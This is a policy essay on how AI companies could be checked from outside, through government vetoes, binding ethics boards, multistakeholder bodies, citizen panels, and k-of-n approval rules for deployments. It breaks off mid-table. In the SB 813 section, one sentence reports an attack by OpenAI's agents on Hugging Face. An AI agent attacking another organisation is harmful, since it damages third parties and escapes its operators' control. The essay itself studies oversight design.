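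Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says that a government can't be neutral towards a company it partly owns. He points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the government also buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. American Action Forum suggests that private directors might change their votes for fear of government retribution. If so, the government could influence a board with only one seat on it.

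The usual answer is that governments can already do most of this without owning a share, by legislating, canceling contracts or testing models before release. That weakens the objection, but laws and prosecutions leave public records and usually reach a court, while pressure applied in a private telephone call and backed by a veto may do neither.

### Which safeguards would help

#### Keep the veto narrow

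Limiting the state's veto to a short list of decisions reduces delay and the scope for unrelated demands. The state could veto a transfer of weights to a foreign buyer, or an exemption of senior executives from access controls. It shouldn't be able to veto a chief executive's appointment, a model's answers on politics, or a company's decision to strengthen safeguards. The rules could allow a refusal only for a listed security reason and forbid officials from asking for anything else in return for approval. These rules would still be hard to enforce in private conversations, as Granite City showed.

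#### Divide the appointments

Having several branches appoint a commission protects it only if different people control those branches, and under S. 4825 one party could control them all. A stronger version would let the majority and minority leaders in each chamber appoint commissioners directly, and would require five of the seven commissioners to approve any intervention. Since no more than four commissioners could come from one party, at least one from outside that party would have to agree.

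That rule would make abuse harder, but it would also make deadlock more likely. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes for its main decisions and may have no more than three members from one party, has often deadlocked. If an AI commission deadlocked, the company should still have to wait before doing anything irreversible.

#### Stagger the terms

Long terms do little to stop one president from appointing a majority if they all end together. Even staggered terms can be too short. If seven commissioners served seven years each and one seat came open every year, a president could fill four seats, a majority, in a single term. Federal Reserve governors serve fourteen years, with one of the seven terms ending every two years, so a president can expect to fill two seats in four years unless other governors resign.

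Fixed terms also depend on protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court has narrowed that protection since *Seila Law* (2020), in which it let the president dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, so a clause like the one in S. 4825 might not survive in court. A company's charter could help by giving the public director a fixed term on the board, so that losing a government job wouldn't also mean losing the seat. Trump's letter gives Shapiro no such protection.

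#### Publish the reasons

S. 4825 would require the commission to publish its shareholder votes at least quarterly and to report each year on what its representatives did on company boards, without revealing confidential information. The reporting clause refers to commissioners who serve on those boards, but another clause bars directors of AI companies from the commission. More importantly, the bill would require a record of votes and positions but not the reasons for them.

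A better rule would require written reasons for every veto and a log of every conversation in which an official discussed a decision the veto covers. The public could see a summary, while a judge and the opposition's senior members on a congressional committee could see the full records. These records would make it harder for a president to start by asking for small private favours, and would give the company's other directors evidence to show a judge when they refused. They wouldn't stop a president who was prepared to ignore the courts.

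## Ethics boards with binding powers

A company that doesn't want to give a government a veto can instead set up an ethics board, a standing body outside line management that reviews the company's conduct. Most ethics boards can only give advice. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gave the first systematic account of how an AI company could build one that reduces risk. The most important earlier work, a white paper from the consultancy Accenture, covered only a handful of the design questions.

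When they wrote, the only ethics board they knew of with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. Since then, OpenAI's safety committee has gained the power to halt a release, and Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, has proposed adopting protections that government agencies use. Meta's board has also had trouble over money, which is relevant to how much such protections can achieve.

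### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues begin with the board's responsibilities and suggest six, which a company could combine:

- advising the directors, who often work part-time and rely on managers for information;
- overseeing releases and publications, because a release is one of the best points at which to prevent accidents and misuse;
- helping to assess particular risks, for instance by commissioning an outside audit;
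- checking whether the company's risk procedures work in practice;
- interpreting the company's ethics principles, which are usually too vague to settle a case;
- hearing from whistleblowers, who may trust the board more than their managers.

Much of this would duplicate other teams' work. The authors justify the duplication as an extra layer of defence, but warn that other teams may take less care if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

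The second choice is the board's legal structure. An external board is a separate legal entity whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding. Its members face less pressure from inside the company, and it could serve several companies. But it takes longer to learn how the company works, and "How to Design an AI Ethics Board" predicts that few companies would accept one. An internal board consists of employees, who can get information more easily, but managers can disband it or punish its members. It can still have influence when managers want its advice. For example, Google DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins.

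The authors favour having a special committee choose the first members, because a bad choice can make the whole board fail. The board should then choose its own new members. Removing someone should require a special majority and a reason such as misconduct, not disagreement over a decision. Most of the boards they list have between 10 and 20 members. Larger boards can handle more cases, but smaller ones reach agreement more easily. Full-time members would understand complex cases better, but none of the existing external boards seemed to require full-time work. Part-time membership would be a serious weakness in a board that had to judge safety tests on a new model.

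Decision rules can change what an ethics board decides. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but if only seven attend, a majority of those present is four. A board that meets only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency. A contract could let the company's directors override the ethics board if at least the same share of them vote to do so. If the ethics board blocked a release by eight votes to two, a seven-member board of directors would need six votes to overrule it. This would restrain a divided board of directors, but not one whose members all owe their seats to the founder.

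The last choice concerns resources. A company that pays the board directly can use the money as leverage, so the authors prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the company funds years ahead. They also warn that managers may delay information or bury it in long documents, so a board should compare several sources. Internal auditors and outside reviewers are probably the most objective.

### What makes a decision binding

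As Schuett and colleagues point out, an ethics board can't force a company to follow its decisions. The board needs some way to penalize or prevent disobedience.

| Basis of the board's power | If the company ignores a decision | How the company could escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A contract with the board | The board can sue | Pay damages, or let the contract expire |
| A provision in the company's own charter | A court may treat the act as void | Amend the charter, unless an outsider must consent |
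| Control of something the company needs | The action can't go ahead | Build a way around the control |
| A public commitment | Members, staff or the public may protest | Announce a new policy |

The paper describes contractual liability as the worst legal consequence of defying an external board. A rich company might accept that cost. A contract clause with a large penalty would help, but the board would also need money for lawyers and be willing to sue the company that funds it.

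A charter provision like U.S. Steel's, which voids certain acts, goes further, but it can't reverse a release of model weights. The ethics board should therefore control something that an irreversible step requires, such as one of the credentials for moving the weights. A system like OpenAI's Control Room, which cuts off research jobs that have lost their authorisation, could in principle take instructions from the board.

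A public commitment depends on embarrassment. Members can publish their objections or resign, and employees with scarce skills can threaten to leave.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018 amid anger over the misuse of users' data and over hate speech. The board selected its first cases in October 2020. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to review a decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can refer cases too. A panel of five members normally decides each case.

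Under the Oversight Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta must carry out each ruling promptly unless doing so could break the law. If identical posts remain up in a similar context, Meta only has to consider whether applying the ruling to them is feasible. The board's policy recommendations are advisory. The board has no authority over Meta's AI models because all its powers under the charter concern content. Meta decides whether to open excluded services, such as WhatsApp, to review.

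The Oversight Board's charter is separate from Meta's corporate charter, and the board rests on contracts and a Delaware trust. In the trust agreement, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the company says only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the board's rulings. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), that agreement overrides the charter if the two conflict. A separate service contract may contain firmer terms, and Barfield, in *Facebook ‘supreme court’ admits ‘frustrations’ in 5 years of work*, describes Meta's commitments on individual posts as legal. According to the Oversight Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta has kept its promise to honour these rulings, so the trust agreement's weaker wording may never have mattered.

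Members have strong job security. They serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and can automatically renew if they have fulfilled their contracts. They can be removed only for breaching the code of conduct, and only if the trustees and two thirds of the other members agree. Meta chose the first co-chairs and appoints the trustees, but the board now selects new members itself.

#### How much it changes

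The Oversight Board can rule on only a tiny fraction of disputes. People post billions of items a day, while the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes 2026 case numbers as high as 31, and one ruling covers five of them. The board's wider influence therefore depends on its advice. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. The board estimates that Meta has implemented 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the board has issued.

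Some of this advice had measurable effects. The board argued that protesters who used a slogan against Iran's supreme leader were expressing a political opinion, not making a threat. Meta agreed to allow the slogan during the protests, and Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. But the 75% is the board's own figure, and it counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change to a major policy.

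Meta made its biggest recent change to content policy without asking its Oversight Board. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company would loosen its rules on contentious speech and replace its American fact-checking programme with a system in which users add notes to posts. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, he reportedly consulted only a "handful" of people at Meta, and the board's co-chair called the changes a surprise. A coalition of more than 250 advocates and organisations urged the board's members to resign together. The board continued its work, and in April it criticised the changes as hasty. Meta later asked the board for advice on extending the notes system to other countries.

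Meta has gone years without acting on some other advice from the Oversight Board. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards work. In a statement on 20 October 2026, the board's co-chairs (2026) complained that Meta still hadn't done so.

#### Who pays for it

Facebook initially put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust, enough for about six years according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). The Oversight Board later announced that Meta had promised another $150 million. Meta can't take this money back after a ruling it dislikes, because its grants are irrevocable, but under the bylaws it decides how much to give next.

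In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Oversight Board's funding significantly and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the board. The following month the board announced new funding to keep it running through 2028. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* notes that in 2024 Meta had pledged at least $30 million a year for three years. The additional $13 million is less than half the minimum pledged for a single year, and funding after 2028 remains unsettled.

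An AI company could copy the trust and the rules on removal from Meta's Oversight Board with few changes. Its board's job would be easier in one respect, because a frontier AI company makes few enough major releases for a board to examine them all, but timing would be harder. The Oversight Board has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90, or within 30 if the case is urgent. Meta's own decision stands in the meantime. That is tolerable for a post, which Meta can restore or remove later, but a board reviewing downloadable weights would need the company to delay the release until it decided.

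### Google's council and Axon's board

In 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and closed it about a week later. The council was supposed to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Two of its members were controversial, and employees petitioned Google to remove them. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how the council was set up. Schuett and colleagues take this as a warning about choosing a board's first members. The episode is little evidence of whether Google would have followed the council's advice, since the council had no time to give any.

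Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, provides a better test because its ethics board operated for three years. The eleven members met officially twice a year and received $5,000 annually, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. Nine of the eleven resigned, which effectively ended the board. Later that year Axon announced a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

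A mass resignation attracts attention, but board members can resign only once, and doing so leaves few critics inside the company. A duty to consult would have let Axon's ethics board argue against the drones before the announcement, but the board could have blocked them only with a right to refuse consent.

### Should companies copy independent agencies?

Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, starts from a problem in OpenAI's internal reviews in 2024. The chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and its membership rotated every year. If a technical team found a danger, the group could disagree and recommend doing nothing. The directors were supposed to check the chief executive, but they got their information from people he had chosen.

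Independent government agencies face similar pressure from presidents. The Federal Reserve's governors serve long, staggered terms, and a president needs cause to remove them. The Fed also pays its costs from interest on securities it holds, so it doesn't depend on Congress for a yearly budget. Caputo would give safety teams inside AI companies similar protection. The teams would report directly to the board of directors or a similar body. The directors would have to ratify appointments, managers couldn't dismiss members at will, and the teams would have a fund that didn't depend on the company's growth.

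Caputo accepts that this would slow executives down and use money that could go elsewhere, and he thinks outside regulation would still be necessary. A more basic objection is that a company's directors can usually withdraw a policy whenever they like, and a founder who elects the directors can replace any who refuse. An agency's protections are more secure because Congress writes them into law, which a president can't repeal alone. Caputo himself cites the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's view that an internal team won't survive unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive.

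Meta's board has most of these protections, and Meta can't simply withdraw them. Members have fixed terms, Meta can't dismiss them, and the board's money is held in a trust. Meta can change the charter only with the agreement of a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board. Members are free enough to criticise Meta in public. But Meta hasn't needed to repeal the protections, because it can make major policy decisions without the board's consent and let the board's money run out.

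An endowment would deal with the second problem. An endowment of $600 million, more than twice Meta's first two contributions combined, would provide $30 million a year if it paid out 5% annually. To deal with the first problem, the founding documents would have to list the major decisions that need the board's consent, and the list would have to be legally entrenched so that the company couldn't shorten it alone. Schuett and colleagues also raise the possibility that an ethics board could appoint one or more of the company's directors. Those directors could at least warn the ethics board if others tried to weaken it.

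### How to tell a binding board from an advisory one

A company can call its board independent regardless of the board's powers, so a reader should check the documents. If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the board is advisory in practice. The other four questions help predict whether a binding board will stay binding.

- Do the documents name decisions that the board can stop, including important ones such as the first internal use of a new model?
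- Must the company wait for the board's answer before it does anything irreversible?
- If the company goes ahead anyway, can someone it doesn't control take it to court or block the action technically?
- Can the board open a case without a referral from managers, and see the original test results?
- Does any cut to the board's powers need the consent of someone the managers and founder can't replace?
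- Can members vote against the company without risking dismissal or the loss of another term?
- Does the board already hold enough money to outlast a long dispute with the company?

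## Multistakeholder control in other critical technologies

A multistakeholder body gives defined votes or vetoes to several kinds of affected group, such as firms, governments, users and experts, whereas companies choose the members of an ethics board for their judgement. None of the AI companies described so far answers to a multistakeholder body, so the evidence has to come from other technologies. ICANN coordinates the internet's names, Intelsat built the first global satellite network, and SWIFT carries payment messages between banks. ICANN fits the definition best, because Intelsat mainly shared control among countries and SWIFT shares it among banks.

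### ICANN and the sale of .org

ICANN is a Californian nonprofit that signs contracts with registries, the organisations that keep the master list of addresses sharing an ending such as .com or .org. The US government oversaw ICANN until October 2016, then handed that role to five bodies called the Empowered Community. They represent regional address registries, managers of country endings such as .uk, businesses and other groups concerned with general endings such as .com, governments, and individual internet users.

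ICANN's board has sixteen voting members. A nominating committee picks eight, and the organizations responsible for IP addresses, country-code domains and generic domains pick two each. Representatives of individual internet users pick one, and ICANN's president holds the last seat. Governments have only a non-voting liaison.

ICANN lists nine powers that the Empowered Community has over this board. It can reject budgets and strategic plans, remove individual directors or recall the whole board, and refuse changes to the most basic bylaws. The GAC, the committee of governments, also lists rights of inspection and investigation. According to the trade publication Domain Incite, a decision needs at least three of the five bodies in favour and no more than one against, so two bodies can block a decision by voting against it, but one cannot. Rejecting a budget or recalling the whole board takes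 four votes in favour, so two bodies can prevent either by abstaining.

The community can also enforce its rights. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* provide for independent panels whose rulings bind ICANN and are enforceable in court. ICANN has given up the right to argue that the community lacks standing to bring a case. But a panel may not replace the board's reasonable business judgement with its own.

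These arrangements were tested in November 2019, when the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, an investment firm. Under the terms described in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), the registry would become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt, and the Internet Society would receive an endowment of $1 billion. The registry's contract required ICANN's written consent to a change of control, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold that consent.

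ICANN and the registry agreed to extend the deadline five times. The board received about 30 briefings and held a public forum, where users of .org objected to losing a registry with a nonprofit mission. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits in the state, urged ICANN to refuse and promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect them. The board refused on 30 April, 168 days after the registry's request. It cited the debt, the loss of the nonprofit mission and untested promises to consult users.

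ICANN's board stopped the sale using an ordinary contract clause, under pressure from a state attorney general who could investigate ICANN. The Empowered Community didn't vote on the sale because its power over asset sales covers only ICANN's own assets, and the registry belonged to the Internet Society. The attorney general's letter probably mattered, but the board had other reasons to refuse, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have refused without his pressure.

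ICANN also refused a request for more information about the deal. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* says that until then the community's only real functions had been approving board appointments and rubber-stamping the budget. The power to dismiss directors may have made the board listen more carefully, but the .org case doesn't show that it did.

### Intelsat's weighted votes

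Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents the satellite consortium as a precedent for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. They invested the capital, paid for their use of the satellites and shared the returns. Comsat, an American company with three directors appointed by the US president, managed the system.

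Each member's votes depended on its expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60% of the votes. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% between them. The American share could never fall below 50.5%, so the United States could block any decision.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, which meant at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then overrule a united Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

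The Europeans accepted these terms because they lacked the technology to build a rival system. In return, they got a promise to negotiate permanent terms later, when they expected to be stronger. Those negotiations began in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect four years later. Comsat stopped managing the system after a transition period, and the American vote could no longer exceed 40%, however much the country used the satellites. Each country got one vote in a new assembly, while other bodies still weighted votes by use.

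The agreements also made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It had to cut prices in rich countries, and because its rules banned price discrimination, it had to cut them in poor countries too. The end of the Cold War also removed much of Washington's reason for supporting it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

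#### The case for an AI version

Forethought argues that Intelsat combined American control with meaningful influence for allies, and that it was set up quickly. The founding agreements came two years after the American law that created Comsat. It helped that the founders started with a few allies and left the hardest questions for later.

Shared control also gave governments a chance to choose the technology. The telephone company AT&T planned medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. The US government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and could serve poorer countries more cheaply, and Intelsat chose these. Forethought suggests that an AI version of Intelsat could similarly fund safe applications and prohibit unsafe ones.

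*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* leaves open whether an international AGI project is desirable. It accepts that AGI would have more military value than communications satellites, which would make countries less willing to share it. One reader of the paper objected that a project with many members could hardly stop the technology from spreading. In response, the paper proposes restricting membership, or at least full technical access, to a few close allies. That would help with secrecy but leave most of the world without a vote.

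Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* gives two further conditions for getting most of the benefit of such a project: it should have a monopoly on developing AGI, and it should make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Intelsat's early voting rule alone would not meet the second condition, because a president who directed 50.5% of the votes could veto any new restriction on himself.

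### SWIFT and the sanctions on Iran

Banks founded SWIFT in 1973 as a Belgian cooperative, and it now carries payment instructions, but not money, between more than 11,000 institutions. Members hold shares roughly in proportion to their use of the network, and SWIFT periodically reallocates them. Members in each of the six countries with the most shares can nominate two directors. Those in each of the next ten countries can nominate one, and those in the remaining countries can nominate up to three between them. The members then elect the board, which has at most 25 directors, so no country supplies more than 8% of a full board.

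Led by Belgium's, the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, oversee SWIFT. They focus on security and reliability and have relied mostly on persuasion. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment records from SWIFT's American data centre. The central banks learned of this in 2002 but considered it outside their oversight role, and the public found out from newspapers in 2006.

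SWIFT had long presented itself as politically neutral. In March 2012 the European Union banned it from serving certain Iranian banks, and it disconnected them two days later. American legislators had also threatened to impose sanctions on SWIFT itself. It reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme.

In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and restored its sanctions. The European Union opposed the sanctions and barred European companies from complying. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway, citing the stability of the wider financial system. Its elected board and its European overseers did not prevent this, probably because its largest members depended on access to dollars. A board that represents users protects them from each other much better than from a state that can punish them.

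### What kept the members together

| | ICANN | Intelsat | SWIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could members leave? | A registry would lose its place in the shared naming system | Hardly at first, more easily once they had other satellites and cables | Yes, but no alternative reached as many banks |
| Who paid? | Mostly registries and the companies that sell domain names | Members, through investment and charges for use | Banks, mainly through fees |
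| How fast did it decide? | 168 days on .org | Two years to found, four to renegotiate | Two days, once EU law left no choice |
| Did one member dominate? | No, after 2016 | The United States, until 1973 | No bank did, but the United States could apply pressure from outside |

Shared control lasted as long as leaving was difficult. Intelsat's members stopped supporting it once they had alternatives, whereas registries and banks still need a network that everyone else uses. ICANN can move faster than it did in the .org case. Its board adopted changes to two articles of its bylaws on 3 May 2026, and the Empowered Community Administration certified the community's consent on 3 July (*Empowered Community Approval Notice*, 2026).

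The payment network Visa is a closer match than these three, none of which began as a founder's company that later gave up control. Bank of America owned the credit card that became Visa. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, Dee Hock persuaded the bank to hand the business to a cooperative of the banks that used the card, arguing that the system would not work if a single institution owned it. Bank of America had a commercial reason to share control, because the card was worth more if rival banks accepted it. An AI company has a much weaker reason, because its model works just as well if its rivals never use it. Visa, too, later passed to ordinary investors.

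### California's SB 813

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) used the word "multistakeholder" for a much looser arrangement. The first version to deal with AI, from March 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations would certify AI models and applications, and withdraw certification from any that no longer met their requirements. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its certification would be a defence in court unless the defendant had acted with intent.

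The bill did not reserve seats or votes for users, workers or any other group. Each organisation would audit its own independence from the AI industry every year, including its funding, its board and the representation of civil society. The attorney general could revoke an organisation's designation but could not modify its plan for assessing AI systems.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of these organisations. It also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. Business groups, by contrast, worried that industry would have too little say. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that other evidence could overturn.

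A January 2026 version of the bill, which Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, added a state commission on AI standards and safety. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law drops the commission but keeps private assessors whom the state has judged competent and independent, now called "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the rules for designating them and suspending those that fall short.

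The law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. An audit that follows the identified standards is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it, so the strong legal protection that worried the committee is gone. Stakeholders advise on standards through working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. These groups have no vote over any company's decisions. The law creates a supply of auditors that a body with a veto could use, but it doesn't create such a body.

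Assessors may charge the companies they assess if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Even so, a company can influence an assessor by deciding whether to hire it again. Investigations can also require expensive computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR, an independent evaluator, used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. A designer should secure such resources in advance, as with an ethics board's money.

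### Citizen panels with a vote

The Collective Intelligence Project would give the public a direct role through a rotating council of experts and ordinary citizens. The council could hold a seat on the company's board, or have a contract with the company as Meta's Oversight Board does. Its decisions might or might not be binding. Separate expert juries would score the severity of results from tests of a model's social effects, where the line between acceptable and unacceptable is unclear.

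The proposal cites the permanent citizens' council in Belgium's German-speaking community as evidence that such bodies can be effective and popular. The council's members are chosen by lot, and they pick topics for larger assemblies, also chosen by lot. The community's parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them. The Belgian system is evidence that randomly chosen citizens can do serious work, but not that a company would obey them.

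Choosing members by lot makes a panel harder to pack, because a founder can't know in advance whom to befriend. But whoever selects the experts and writes the briefing papers can still steer the panel, so an organisation the company doesn't control should do both. A panel also needs time to learn. It could reasonably decide a model's standing rules on political questions, or which uses the company should never allow, but it would be badly placed to judge within a few days whether a new model's hacking abilities made internal deployment too risky, partly because many of its members could not see the secret test results.

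A single board seat would give a panel as little power as it gives a government. A veto over a short list of changes, such as weakening the model's published rules, would be a better use of the same public authority. The Collective Intelligence Project separately suggests giving an outside organisation a golden share that could stop specific violations of a company's mission. The organisation could hold the share permanently and vote it as each new panel instructed, which would give temporary panels a lasting legal right.

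### What an AI company could copy

ICANN's voting rule would work in any company that put it in its charter. Five bodies representing, say, staff, safety researchers, users, the public and a government could approve a listed decision with three votes in favor and no more than one against. The charter could also copy ICANN's promise not to contest the community's right to bring a case. ICANN's rules for urgent requests would also help. An ordinary request for reconsideration can take 135 days, but a committee must make its recommendation on an urgent one within seven days of receiving the complete request, if feasible.

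Intelsat's 60-day fallback suits decisions that a company can reverse, such as a budget. It would be dangerous for releasing downloadable weights, because managers could get a lower voting threshold just by waiting. Intelsat's promise to renegotiate would also be less useful at an AI company. The United States accepted it partly because it expected its technological lead to shrink, whereas a founder who expects AI to make him more powerful has a strong reason to delay the talks. The charter should therefore state the later division of votes and the date it takes effect.

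Weighting votes by use, as SWIFT does, would work badly for an AI company. SWIFT's largest users would suffer most if the network failed, so they have good reason to keep it safe. An AI company's largest customers would often want new models early, while stolen weights or a secretly loyal model could harm millions of people who had never bought anything from the company. Votes should go to the people who would bear the risk, including those who aren't customers.

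ICANN could stop the .org sale because the registry had no alternative to ICANN. An AI company's customers can buy from a competitor, its researchers can join one, and if a panel delays a release, a rival may take the market. A cloud provider could make its services conditional on the panel's consent, but a company with its own data centres could ignore that. A government could create a real bottleneck by requiring a licence for the largest training runs and giving a multistakeholder body a vote on each licence. Companies could still move abroad unless other countries did the same. Intelsat's founders dealt with a similar problem by agreeing at first not to build separate systems, which was much easier to agree to while most of them couldn't build one.

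## Requiring several independent approvals for major deployments

A company could prevent one person from deciding alone, without an outside licensing body, by requiring k-of-n approval in its charter. Under this rule, an action needs the consent of at least k of n named approvers, such as three of five. No single approver can push a deployment through, or block one if k is less than n. The rule suits deployments that the company can't undo or that give a few insiders a capability others lack, rather than routine updates.

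### Two keys and split secrets

The best-known precedent for this rule is the two-person rule for American nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers turn separate keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. But the officers only check that an order is genuine, and the president can give that order alone. An AI company would have the same gap if two engineers had to authorise every transfer of model weights but the chief executive could order a transfer alone.

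Banks call their version dual control. Two employees each know half of a vault's combination, or one enters a large payment and another releases it, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. The second approval adds little protection if one intruder can steal both employees' passwords. In 2016, hackers who had broken into the network of Bangladesh's central bank used stolen credentials to send payment orders over SWIFT and took $81 million.

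In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it, while k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. For a three-of-five rule, the key is the height of a parabola at x = 0, and each person gets one other point on the curve. Any three people can work out the parabola, and therefore the key, from their points, but two people's points are consistent with every possible key.

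A company could split the key that unlocks a model's weights in this way. The approvers should use it to sign the exact file under review, so that managers can't get consent for one version and release another. In some signature schemes, the approvers never assemble the whole key, so no one can keep a copy of it. None of this helps if an unlocked copy of the weights remains on the research computers, which staff use every day.

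### Two kinds of error

Any approval rule can let through something harmful or stop something useful. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure affects the balance between these errors. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each evaluator in turn approves it. In a polyarchy, approval from any one evaluator is enough. If each of two evaluators independently approves a project with probability p, it goes ahead with probability p² in the hierarchy and 1 − (1 − p)² in the polyarchy, which is also the formula for the unilateralist's curse.

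Suppose each of two evaluators accepts 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. A hierarchy, which requires both to approve, accepts 81% of good projects and 4% of bad ones. A polyarchy, which requires only one approval, accepts 99% and 36%. Which is better depends on how common bad projects are and how much damage they do. In a later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) looked for the best committee size and level of consensus, taking into account the cost of evaluation, including members' time.

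With n approvers who each say yes independently with probability p, the chance of at least k approvals is the sum, for j from k to n, of

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

In this example, a company has five approvers and a leader who wants to deploy something dangerous. The leader has a 20% chance of having captured each approver, independently of the others. Captured approvers say yes, and the rest see the danger and refuse. When a deployment is safe, each approver has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing it. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. The last column of the table adds a 10% chance that the leader captures all the approvers together.

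| Approvals needed | Dangerous deployment passes | Safe deployment stopped | Dangerous deployment passes, with shared capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single approver | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.001% | 71% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.05% | 34% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 15% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.1% | 11% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% | 10% |

Leaving shared capture aside for now, requiring three approvals out of five lets through fewer dangerous deployments and wrongly stops fewer safe ones than relying on a single approver. Requiring more than three stops more dangerous deployments but also more safe ones. If one proposal in twenty is dangerous, going from three approvals to four is worthwhile only if a dangerous deployment does at least 27 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a safe one. Going from four to five requires a ratio of about 970. A company might reasonably require three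 approvals for a stronger chatbot and four for downloadable weights. Unanimity is hard to justify unless the danger is extreme, because it would stop two in five safe deployments.

### When one leader reaches several approvers

The low figures in the second column depend on the leader having to win over each approver separately. If he appoints them all, pays them all or controls what they all read, he may get them together. With a 10% chance of that, the risk becomes

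0.1 + 0.9 × (the risk when capture is independent),

which is about 15% under three of five and 10% under unanimity. No threshold can bring it below 10%.

Adding approvers hardly helps. Requiring approval from five of nine approvers would still let a dangerous deployment through about 12% of the time. Keeping the original five approvers and halving the chance of shared capture would let one through 10.5% of the time. Independence therefore matters more than number, and a designer with limited political influence should use it to improve how the company appoints approvers before asking for more of them.

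Partial dependence can be just as bad. Suppose three of the five approvers owe their positions to the leader, and there is a 10% chance that he captures those three together. If three approvals are required, the risk is 15%, the same as if he had a 10% chance of capturing all five, because his three are enough. If four are required, he also needs one of the two outsiders, and the risk falls to about 4%. The threshold should therefore be higher than the number of approvers whom any one person can appoint, pay or dismiss.

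The chief executive shouldn't count as one of the five approvers for a deployment he has proposed. His approval is certain, so a three-of-five rule requires only two approvals from the other four. This raises the risk from 5.8% to 18%, even if the other approvers are captured independently of one another.

These calculations also treat everyone who isn't captured as a perfect judge of danger, but all five could misjudge it if they read the same misleading summary.

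### Who could hold the approvals

As of late November 2026, several bodies that could act as approvers already exist, but most have no right to stop anything.

| Possible approver | How far it exists | Can it stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Every company has one | Yes, and at OpenAI he normally makes the decision |
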